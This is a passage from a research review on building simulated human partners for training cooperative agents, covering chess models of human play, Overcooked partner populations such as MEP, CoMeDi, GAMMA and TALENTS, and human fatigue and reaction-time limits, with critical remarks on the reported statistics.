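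The current leader is Maia-3. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that it matches 57.1% of human moves, against 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. Its predecessor as leader, at 55.9%, was Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie also predicts how long people think and when they resign. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 points on average. Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a point on a line between two learned vectors, one for no skill at all and one for engine-level play:

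$$e_k=\Big(1-\frac{k}{5000}\Big)e_{\text{weak}}+\frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A researcher can therefore simulate a player of any strength, including one between two bands. Modeling a single player also now takes fewer games. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting the original Maia to one person took at least 5,000 of that person's games, while Maia4All, the method of *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs about 20. For Go, a KataGo network predicts human moves by strength and era.

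A proxy can match a novice's moves while having more than a novice's knowledge. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer then raised its share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the network represented the threat internally even when it blundered, whereas many real beginners presumably don't see the threat at all. This difference would matter for a proxy that is supposed to learn, because it would have little left to learn, but not for one that only has to produce a beginner's moves.

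### Strong agents with weak partners

With proxies at different skill levels, researchers can train a strong agent to work with a weak partner. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this in two team versions of chess (*Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, 2024). In the first, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior member of the team plays it. In the second, called hand and brain, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move with it. The junior was the Maia model for 1100-rated players, and the opposing team was Leela paired with the same Maia model.

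The paper describes three kinds of senior. One used Maia's predictions to search ahead. Another calculated the expected result over the next two moves, allowing for who might play them. The third was Leela with further training in mixed teams. All three beat Leela's team in both versions of the game. The two-move calculator took 66.5% of the points in the coin-toss game, and the Maia-based searcher did best at hand and brain, with about 60%. The calculator and the searcher were better partners than Leela but much weaker players, scoring only 14% and 0.5% against it in ordinary chess.

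In the coin-toss games, the calculator gave up slightly more winning chance per move than Leela (1.37 percentage points against 1.16), but its junior gave up less than Leela's junior (3.37 against 4.21). Part of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing junior, which wouldn't help in a kitchen task, where there is no opponent. The retrained version of Leela showed no immediate helping effect on its own junior.

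Hamade and colleagues then paired the seniors with different juniors. Seniors designed for the 1900-level Maia also worked with the 1100-level one, but those designed for the weaker Maia sometimes failed with the stronger one, perhaps because it did not fall for traps the seniors relied on. Paired with models of 23 individual players, a calculator that assumed a generic Maia of similar rating won significantly in 18 cases, with a median score of 53.3%. Another test used a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100-level Maia. Seniors trained for one of these two juniors lost when paired with the other, because the juniors made different mistakes. If this holds in the kitchen, an agent trained with a checkpoint that scores like a beginner could still be unprepared for real beginners.

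None of the juniors was a person, though *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) mistakenly cites the result as one about human players. People did play hand and brain with an AI partner in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but that study examined how they switched roles.

### Estimating a partner's level during play

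An agent that has trained with partners at several skill levels still has to work out the level of its current partner. In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted checkpoints into low, medium and high groups and trained a classifier to recognize a partner's group from its past play. The agent updates this estimate at the start of each episode and acts on it. To get more variety, they made new partners by averaging the action probabilities of several policies with random weights. They found that mixing policies within a group gave more varied behavior than mixing across the whole population, which fits the earlier point that a blend of everybody tends toward the middle. PECAN beat its rivals in all five kitchens when paired with a cloned human proxy, and the paper reports that it also did best with people. However, the classifier's labels describe how long a network had trained, so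 a person gets the label of whichever networks they most resemble.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, replace the single skill level with a list of things the partner can or cannot do. Their version of Overcooked has ten, including chopping, delivering and handling each vegetable. After each task, their method, CE-CM, draws 500 possible lists, simulates how the team would have done the task with each one, and keeps the lists whose simulated run resembles the real one. If more than half of these include an ability, the agent assumes the partner has it and plans the next task accordingly. With simulated partners in a household game, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. In Overcooked, they were wrong on 18% to 20% of the abilities. Knowing what a partner can do also often leaves several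 sensible plans open, and the agent's plans in Overcooked clashed with its partner's about as often as before for two of the three types of partner.

People made this problem worse, because they seldom followed the one plan that CE-CM had simulated. The researchers therefore developed CE-CM-Div, which compares the observed play with up to 50 different simulated runs for each list of abilities. They tested both versions on 225 recorded games by 15 people, whose abilities the software had restricted in one of three ways. CE-CM-Div was wrong on 29%, 39% and 27% of the abilities for the three types, against 49%, 75% and 46% for CE-CM. These error rates are still high. The first type could not handle three vegetables, and the third could not handle two plates or deliver, so assuming that players of these two types could do everything would have been wrong on only about 30% of the abilities. Because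 the study used recordings, no agent adapted to these people as they played. An on-off list also cannot describe the most common kind of novice, who can chop an onion but only slowly.

### Moving between levels

The proxies in this section have a level of skill but, with one partial exception, cannot improve. FCP draws a checkpoint and freezes it. The Maia models take a rating as an input, which stays the same unless a researcher changes it. Tang and colleagues describe Maia-2 as capturing how people improve, but the network learned from different people at different ratings. Raising the rating from 1100 to 1500 shows what 1500-rated players do, but not which of their habits an 1100-rated player would pick up first or how long that would take.

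Some chess models do change their play within a game. When Dziwniel and Lu held positions fixed and reduced the time left on the clock, their model's blunder rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%. *Otter* (2026) also uses the clock and the history of the game, and matches 55.23% of human moves, compared with 47.61% for a version given only the position. These models describe a player whose skill is constant but whose moves vary with time pressure or a plan already underway.

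The CE-CM work is the partial exception. It reports that the method adapts when a simulated partner's abilities change over time, but those changes are imposed on the partner and do not come from practice. CE-CM's formula also pools the evidence from every task so far, so observations from before a change would still affect the estimate.

It would be easy to build a crude proxy that improves, by switching from a middle checkpoint to a finished one halfway through a session or raising Maia-3's rating a little after each game. It is harder to know how fast the proxy should improve. Chess has millions of games sorted by skill, but a player's skill rarely changes much in one evening. People improve at Overcooked within minutes, but there are only a few of the 2019 recordings. The 20 consecutive episodes that McDonald and Gonzalez recorded from each pair would be a better starting point.

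## Populations of varied partners

Checkpoints mostly give an agent partners who are better or worse at the same job. People also differ in which jobs they prefer, which way they walk and what they expect the other cook to do. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the usual way to prepare an agent for this: build a diverse population of partners, then train the agent as a best response to all of them. If $P$ is the distribution from which each episode's partner comes, the agent approximates

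$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim P}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

In Fictitious Co-Play, $P$ gives equal weight to 96 saved networks. Later methods change which partners are in $P$, how often each appears, or both.

How often each partner appears in training matters because an agent can often raise its average score more by improving slightly with many easy partners than by improving greatly with one hard partner. With nine capable partners and one awkward one, raising the score with each capable partner from 100 to 110 adds 9 points to the average, while raising the score with the awkward one from 0 to 60 adds only 6. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) therefore ranks partners from easiest to hardest by the agent's current performance with them, and draws each with probability proportional to the cube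 of its rank. With 15 partners, the hardest gets about 23% of the episodes and the easiest almost none. Always drawing the hardest partner would maximize the agent's score with its worst partner instead of its average score.

### Ways to make partners differ

The same paper introduces an entropy bonus, from which the method takes its name, MEP (maximum entropy population). Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average of the $n$ partners' policies:

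$$\bar\sigma(b\mid s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i(b\mid s)$$

During training, each partner receives the task reward plus $-\alpha\log\bar\sigma(b\mid s)$, so moves that are rare in the population earn a larger bonus. If one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, the population's average policy is an even split and the bonus is high. If both partners instead choose by coin toss, the average and the bonus are the same. Zhao and colleagues wanted both kinds of variety. Differences between partners are more useful to the agent, however, because it can learn a partner's habit but can't predict a coin toss.

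MEP scored higher than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play with the cloned human proxy in all five standard kitchens. It also had the highest average score with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about level with pairs of people. However, the MEP study used 10 training runs for its version of Fictitious Co-Play, compared with 32 in the original, and reused the 2019 study's scores for self-play agents paired with people.

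*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) takes a more direct route, giving partners preferences that the agent can't see. Its method, HSP (hidden-utility self-play), adds a private reward to the shared one. In the simplest form,

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\sum_k w_k\,e_k(s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

where $e_k$ is 1 when event $k$ happens, such as the partner picking up a dish, and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* builds a population of 24 partners on the same principle. A partner there might gain 20 points whenever it chops an ingredient and lose 30 whenever it washes a plate, which leaves the washing-up to the agent. These preferences look a good deal more human than random moves. However, a researcher has to think of the events first, so nobody in the population will dislike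 being crowded unless somebody has written an event for crowding. The HSP paper lists this need for domain knowledge as a limitation, along with the computing cost.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that different actions needn't amount to different conventions. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work perfectly well with each other's partners. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that are incompatible. It trains partners one after another, and each new partner $\sigma_n$ maximizes

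$$J(\sigma_n,\sigma_n)-\alpha\,J(\sigma_n,\sigma^*)+\beta\,J_M(\sigma_n,\sigma^*)$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the earlier partner it works with best. The first term rewards success with its own copies, and the second penalizes success in cross-play.

A partner trained with only those two terms can sabotage cross-play. It can put a plate in an odd place at the start, check whether the other cook responds as its own copy would, and do nothing for the rest of the game if the response differs. Cross-play scores would then be low even if the two conventions were nearly the same. The third term, mixed-play, prevents this. A mixed-play episode starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without notice to self-play, and only the second part counts toward the score. A partner that stops cooperating after an unexpected response therefore risks lowering its own self-play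 score. In a toy game where two players move along a beam, partners trained without mixed-play stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games, while those trained with mixed-play never did.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent to play well with copies of itself while imitating all the conventions they had found, and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 for self-play (p < .001 for each comparison). People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25.

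### GAMMA: a generative model of partners

However carefully researchers choose its members, a list of partners has gaps. The method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, GAMMA, learns from the list how to generate new partners. It describes each partner by a latent variable $z$, a vector of 16 numbers that could stand for style, skill or speed. No one labels these numbers, and a neural network learns what they mean from recorded play. Each $z$ defines a partner $\sigma_z$, and the agent maximizes

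$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[J(\pi,\sigma_z)\big]$$

The recordings can come from people or from simulated partners. For simulated partners, the researchers took an existing population (24 saved networks for Fictitious Co-Play), paired its members evenly and recorded 100,000 games. They used 70% of these games for training, cut into pieces of 100 timesteps.

The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder $q_\phi(z\mid\tau)$ reads a piece of play $\tau$ and returns a bell curve over the values of $z$ that could have produced it. A decoder $p_\theta$ takes a value of $z$ and the partner's history so far, $\tau_{<t}$, and predicts the partner's next action. The two parts train together to maximize

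$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(\cdot\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p_\theta(b_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, so $z$ has to carry whatever distinguishes one partner from another. The second measures how far the encoder's answer strays from a standard bell curve centered on zero. Without it, the encoder could give every recorded game its own isolated spot, and a value drawn from the space between might decode into nonsense. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and the researchers mostly kept the version in which the second quantity was near 32. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of this term, evidently a slip, since the follow-up paper has a minus.)

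To train the agent, the researchers draw a new $z$ from the standard normal distribution for each episode, keep it fixed throughout, and let the decoder play the partner. The agent learns by PPO and never sees $z$. When the researchers tried showing it $z$, the agent learned faster at first and then got worse, because it had overfitted to the encoder.

GAMMA's partners differ slightly from the varied partners defined earlier. In the formal description, the partner acts on the current state and $z$, but the actual decoder also has a memory, so it could in principle reproduce people adjusting to each other if the recordings contained that. However, a piece of 100 timesteps is only a quarter of a standard episode, and the simulated recordings come from networks that had stopped learning before the recording. The decoder therefore has little adaptation to copy.

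A small amount of human data can steer which partners the model generates. The researchers run the human recordings $D_h$ through the encoder and average the results:

$$\bar z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(\cdot\mid\tau)}[z],\qquad p_h(z)=\mathcal N(\bar z,I)$$

Training then draws partners from $p_h$, so they cluster around a typical person instead of the middle of the simulated population. The spread is still $I$, the same in every direction, so the sampling uses no information from the recordings about how much people differ or in what respects.

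The researchers also fine-tune the model on the same recordings, which are the 2019 games for Counter Circuit and 38 games of about 400 timesteps for a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. In the new kitchen, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. With so little data, the result depends on how much of the model the researchers adjust. In an early test with people, fine-tuning the whole model gave a better agent in Counter Circuit than fine-tuning only the decoder (92 points against 83), but a far worse one in the new kitchen (34 against 104). A stronger penalty on the second term largely fixed this.

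In the main study, 80 people played with nine agents. The table gives the average scores with people for each source of training partners, first for agents trained on it directly and then for agents trained on it through GAMMA.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
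| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP steered by human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though not significantly for MEP in Counter Circuit (p = .64). In the eighth, with human recordings in the new kitchen, the difference was also not significant (p = .07). The steered version did best in both kitchens, but in the new one its lead over the agent trained with a plain cloned model was not significant (p = .43). The paper reports that the steered version beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but its scores show an advantage of about 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in the new kitchen. Some of the other comparisons have p-values as low as $10^{-113}$, far smaller than at most 80 games per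 agent could plausibly give. The test may have counted something smaller than a game as an observation, which would overstate the certainty.

CoMeDi's low scores in the new kitchen show that a generative model can fill gaps between the partners it learned from but won't produce a strategy that none of them used. CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes, because a partner making onion soup and one making tomato soup can irreversibly spoil each other's pots, and mixed-play discourages such conflicts. GAMMA learned from this population and never used tomatoes either.

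### GOAT: searching for difficult partners

Drawing $z$ at random wastes practice on partners the agent already handles well. GOAT, the method of *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, keeps a trained GAMMA-style model frozen and adds an adversary, a small network that chooses $z$ to expose the agent's weaknesses. If the adversary simply minimized the team's score, it would pick useless partners, and in one test it did settle on a partner that stood in a corner. So it maximizes regret instead:

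$$\mathrm{Regret}(z)=J(\sigma_z,\sigma_z)-J(\pi,\sigma_z)$$

A partner that scores 100 with its own copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 40. The partner in the corner scores nothing with its own copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The adversary can't train a partner to sabotage the game either, because it can't alter the frozen model. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, the adversary switches to another.

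In the study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from MEP or from GAMMA trained on MEP. The researchers suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. That seems doubtful, because the steered version of GAMMA, which the GOAT study did not include, scored 91 in that kitchen in the earlier study, against 76 for MEP. The GOAT study's p-values, as low as $10^{-181}$ with 40 people, raise the same question as GAMMA's.

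### CECP: varied kitchens as well as partners

In all these methods the agent trains in the kitchen where it will later work, so it can memorize routines that depend on that floor plan. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* argues that varied partners alone often fail to prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones, and varies the surroundings by making some states off-limits in training. In CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play), Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington vary the whole kitchen. They first train partners by self-play across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and save early, middle and late checkpoints. The agent then trains with these frozen partners, again across random kitchens. With $J_m$ for the score in kitchen $m$, it maximizes

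$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M,\ \sigma\sim P}\big[J_m(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

The agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen from its memory and its own action. Doing this well requires anticipating what the partner will do, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of the partner. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

In the study with people, each of the 73 participants played with six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, including MEP and CoMeDi, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in the one where they were tested. People also rated CECP as more adaptive and less frustrating. Like the GOAT and TALENTS papers, this one charts the human scores without printing the averages.

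CECP produced the best agent from the least varied population, at least by the usual measure. Zhang and colleagues computed how much the partners in each population disagree about what to do in the same state, where 0 means they all choose the same action. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, CoMeDi's population scored 0.43, MEP's 0.34, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and CECP's 0.30. The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably account for much of CECP's success, so the comparison doesn't show that variety among partners is unimportant. It does suggest that counting different actions is a poor way to predict how useful a population will be, which was the original argument for CoMeDi.

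### TALENTS: following a partner that changes midway

All the methods so far leave the agent to work out its partner implicitly. TALENTS, the method of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, does it openly. It trains a generative model much like GAMMA's, then sorts the values of $z$ into clusters, 11 of them in one kitchen, and treats each as a type of partner. During training the agent knows which type it is playing with. In a real game it keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ types and acts on the heaviest. After every move by the partner it updates the weights in two steps:

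$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_\theta(b_t\mid z_c,s_t)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The first step gives more weight to types that predicted the move. The second, called fixed share, takes a fraction $\alpha$ of all the weight and spreads it evenly across the types. With the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.4$ and 11 types, no type falls below 3.6% of the total weight.

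This minimum matters if the partner changes. Suppose one type predicts the partner better than a second type does, by 0.1 in log-probability per move. With $\eta=0.2$ and no sharing, the second type has about one 26-billionth of the first type's weight after 1,200 moves. If the partner then switches to the second type, the agent needs another 1,200 moves of equally good evidence to make the two weights equal. With sharing, the second type's weight can recover quickly.

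The researchers tested this by pairing the agent with a simulated partner from outside its training set, then replacing that partner at timestep 1,200 of 2,400 with another that had different preferences. The version without sharing kept its belief in the first partner and earned less in the second half than the full method did. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports this result as an average over four kitchens. *CooT* (2025) reports slower recovery, across episodes. When its partner in Coordination Ring switched, for example from one that avoided standing still to one that avoided picking up dishes, the agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and at most six, to reach its usual score with the new partner.

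The TALENTS researchers recruited 119 people and assigned each to one of three kitchens. Everyone played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an ordinary best response to the population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and people rated it above the ordinary best response for fluency and trust. The degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis after the researchers removed inactive participants. In simulation, TALENTS scored lower than the ordinary best response in Forced Coordination, with 57 points against 79, when both trained on the preference-based population. The researchers attribute this to the many unhelpful partners TALENTS met in training. A cook in that kitchen can't finish a soup alone, so it scores almost nothing with such partners.

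### Variety between partners is not change within one

In the swap test, the second partner arrived at timestep 1,200 regardless of what the agent had done. Similarly, in the populations above, the agent can learn about the partner's type $z$ but can't change it. So during training, an action can earn points or reveal something about the partner, but teaching the partner has no value because the partner's type stays the same.

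A hypothetical example shows how this can lower the agent's score. Half of all partners circle the kitchen clockwise and half counterclockwise. The agent scores 120 points a game if it goes the same way as its partner and 40 if it doesn't. It can also stay put and pass onions over the counter, which scores 90 with any partner, or watch its partner for a while and then go the same way, which scores 105. The last column replaces the fixed partners with people who switch to the agent's direction after two games if they started out going the opposite way.

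| Agent's policy | Clockwise partner | Counterclockwise partner | Average, fixed partners | Average over ten games, people who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go clockwise | 120 | 40 | 80 | 112 |
| Pass over the counter | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Watch, then match | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

Training with the fixed population favors watching and matching. A steady clockwise route scores worst in that training, though it is the best choice with people who learn. If watching lost the agent more than 30 points instead of 15, the best response to the population would be to pass onions over the counter with everybody, and the agent would have no reason to find out who its partner was. Drawing hard partners more often also favors passing over the counter, because it penalizes any policy that fails badly with a few of them.

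The trained agents don't seem to rely entirely on one routine. In *PopGen* (2026), an agent trained with a varied population serves the soup when its partner fetches onions, and fetches onions when its partner takes the dish, but it might simply be responding to the current state. The evidence from CECP is stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's choices in identical states with partners from different stages of training. In one state in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, evidently counting on the partner to finish that soup. With a weak partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion. Across all five kitchens, the partner's stage affected the agent's choices more than chance would explain. So the agent does adapt to its partner, although it can't change the partner's policy.

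Perhaps a wide enough population makes up for this. At any given moment an adapting person is still playing in some particular way. If the population includes each of the ways they pass through, the agent will have practised for all of them, even though no single partner ever moved from one to the next. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for people who don't adapt. Suppose that in every state some partner in the population gives each action a probability within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the person's, and that it is the same partner throughout. If $C$ is the agent's lowest score with anyone in the population, its score with the person is more than

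$$C\,(1-\epsilon)^T$$

over $T$ timesteps. In a standard episode of 400 timesteps, a match within 1% guarantees less than 2% of $C$, and even a match within 0.1% guarantees only 67%. Real scores would usually be far better than this worst case, but the theorem by itself offers little reassurance. Extending it to people who learn is harder still. Their learning could count as part of one large policy that depends on everything that has happened so far, but a partner that acts only on the current state can't stay close to such a policy.

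The data from CoMeDi's study with people support the reply better. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match moments of play to the eight conventions they had found. Of 5,000 moments, it assigned 2,349 to a single convention with more than 50% confidence. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, and nobody kept to one convention throughout. The first convention was the self-play policy, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score with people. Much of the benefit of the other conventions therefore probably came from handling moments when people departed from their usual one. The analysis doesn't show whether they did so because they were adapting to the agent or because they had never been consistent.

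A wide variety of partners thus seems to help an agent cope when a person does something new, and methods like TALENTS help it notice that the person has changed. Neither gives the agent a reason to keep going clockwise in the example above, since that helps only if its persistence changes the partner. The human studies of GAMMA, GOAT, TALENTS and CECP could hardly have revealed this benefit, because they covered only first meetings. The agent that always goes clockwise would average 80 points in a single game, against 105 for the one that watches and matches its partner, but it would overtake that agent if each played ten games with the same person.

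## Fatigue, reaction time and limited perception

The partners in a population may differ in skill, preferences or conventions, but most of them see the whole kitchen, react without delay, and play as well at the end of a session as at the start. People, by contrast, get tired, take time to react and overlook things.

### Attention over time

The vigilance decrement is the decline in performance during a long, attention-demanding task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still dispute its cause after more than 75 years. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of the decline occurs in the first 15.

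Performance can decline within ten minutes. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task. Digits appeared for a quarter of a second each, and the students pressed the space bar for every digit except 3. From start to finish, an index of accuracy fell by 6.9% and the variability of response times rose by 44.6%. Reported mind wandering rose by 26% or 36%, depending on the analysis, and it tended to rise most in the students whose accuracy fell most. A motivation rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about a third less growth in response time variability, but the students gave these ratings after the task, so performing poorly may have lowered them.

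People also differ in how much they slow down. In a 30-minute reaction test reported in *Postural control as a function of time-of-day*, individual changes between the first and last six minutes ranged from 5.2% faster to 11.3% slower. At the group's average reaction time of 317 ms, an 11.3% slowdown is about 36 ms. The decline doesn't have to be steady, either. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* found that mind wandering increased from the first to the second of four blocks of trials and then leveled off.

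A person who responds to fewer signals over time may have stopped noticing them, or may want to be surer before responding. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that the second explanation accounts for much of the decline. A proxy would have to detect only larger changes to model the first, and hesitate before responding to model the second. These laboratory tasks are all dull by design, and a busy kitchen probably holds people's attention better.

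### Physical fatigue in work with robots

*Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, cites studies in which operators grew more tired the longer they worked and the performance of the whole system fell. It also reports that robots that adapt to physical fatigue can reduce people's effort.

Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2018), in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, built a robot of this kind for sawing and polishing. It begins by following the person and learning the movement. When the person's estimated fatigue reaches a set level, the robot takes over the heavy part of the work. The estimate $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and comes from sensors that measure muscle activity:

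$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\begin{cases}(1-V)\,A/C & \text{while the muscle works}\\ -V\,R/C & \text{while it rests}\end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the muscle's activity as a share of its maximum, $C$ its endurance and $R$ its rate of recovery. At a steady effort, halving $A$ doubles the time to reach any given level of fatigue. The person's tiredness therefore depends on how much of the work the robot does, so this person is a responsive partner rather than a drifting one. The model needs calibrating for each person, which the researchers did by asking people to hold a muscle effort until it became uncomfortable.

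In *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models*, Voleti and Poullis (2026) also simulated the person. Their virtual user presses buttons in mid-air with an arm driven by 32 muscles. A fatigue model that includes recovery then estimates tiredness from the recorded muscle activity. The predicted differences between button layouts matched the trends in people, and people found the layout chosen with the simulation less tiring. But the software calculates fatigue after the movements have been made, so tiredness apparently doesn't affect how well the simulated user presses the buttons.

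### Teachers who give less feedback

Similar changes appear when people teach an agent. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 498 museum visitors who spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a Mario game, pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The amount of feedback per 200 timesteps rose early and then fell sharply. Once the agent could run to the right and finish a level, trainers began using feedback to teach extras such as picking up mushrooms, and the agent's score dropped.

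In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), people taught a robot over five rounds and received positive feedback on their teaching. The share who increased their teaching effort fell from 54% in the first round to 29% in the fifth when the feedback took account of their intentions, and from 47% to 27% when it reported only the robot's performance.

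Neither result has to mean that people were tired, because a teacher has less to correct once the learner does well. The method in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) accounts for this by treating feedback as dependent on the learner's current behavior. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) provides some evidence against fatigue. The success rate of people teaching robots changed by an average of only −0.6% between the first and second halves of the experiments, with a standard deviation of 9.3%. However, success rate measures how well the teaching worked rather than how much of it people did, and the teachers had time to rest because the experiments ran over several days.

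### Partners with built-in limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give simulated partners some human limits. The partners play a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the left and right thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The game runs at 50 frames a second, and three delays affect each simulated partner's actions.

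| Delay | Effect on the partner | Range across partners |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | It sees the game as it was a moment ago | 80–110 ms |
| Motor | Its input takes effect late | 60–80 ms |
| Recovery | It has to wait before starting another input | 120–150 ms |

The length of each delay varies from one input to the next. It is the sum of a draw from a bell curve and a draw from an exponential distribution:

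$$d=X+E,\qquad X\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad E\sim\mathrm{Exp}(\text{mean }\tau)$$

The exponential part produces the occasional long delays typical of human reaction times. $\tau$ is 10 ms for the motor delay and 30 ms for processing and recovery, so about one processing delay in 20 exceeds $\mu$ by more than 90 ms. The mean of this distribution is $\mu+\tau$, although the paper calls $\mu$ the mean. If the ranges in the table refer to $\mu$, processing and motor delays together average 180–230 ms, not the 140–190 ms the paper gives. The software draws new delays at the start of each landing and whenever the partner begins a new input. Every press lasts at least 80 ms.

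The partner also misses small changes in horizontal speed, vertical speed and tilt. For each of these it keeps the last value it noticed, and it registers a new value only when the difference is large enough. For speed, the threshold is

$$\max\big(0.02,\ (0.07+0.04p)\,|v_{\text{last}}|\big)$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each partner. If $p$ is 0.5 and the last speed noticed was 0.5, the partner notices nothing until the speed has changed by 0.045. Slow changes add up, so they register eventually. The threshold for tilt starts at roughly 2.6 to 4.6 degrees, depending on the partner. The software halves it when the craft seems to be within 10 degrees of upright and quarters it within 2, because people judge angles more finely there, so the smaller values apply during much of a controlled descent. The rate of rotation gets through unfiltered, however, and Simmons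 and colleagues acknowledge that a partner might use it to work out the tilt.

They trained 45 of these partners and then froze them. Each partner had learned to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits. In each episode of the agent's training, a random one of the 45 worked the side thrusters while the agent worked the main engine.

To compare the limited partners with people, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 colleagues and acquaintances from their department, all new to the game, to each make ten landings alone. They compared 22 features of play using energy distance, which is zero when two groups play identically. The distance from the human group was 4.12 for the limited partners and 7.41 for agents without limits. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart. The table shows some of the averages.

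| Feature | People | Limited partners | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score (standard deviation) | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

The limits clearly make the partners' presses more like people's. But the partners designed to react slowly still corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took. They may have anticipated the tilt from the unfiltered rate of rotation. Or the people may have been slow because they were beginners who did not yet know what to do, which delays can't reproduce. The limited partners' scores also varied much less than people's.

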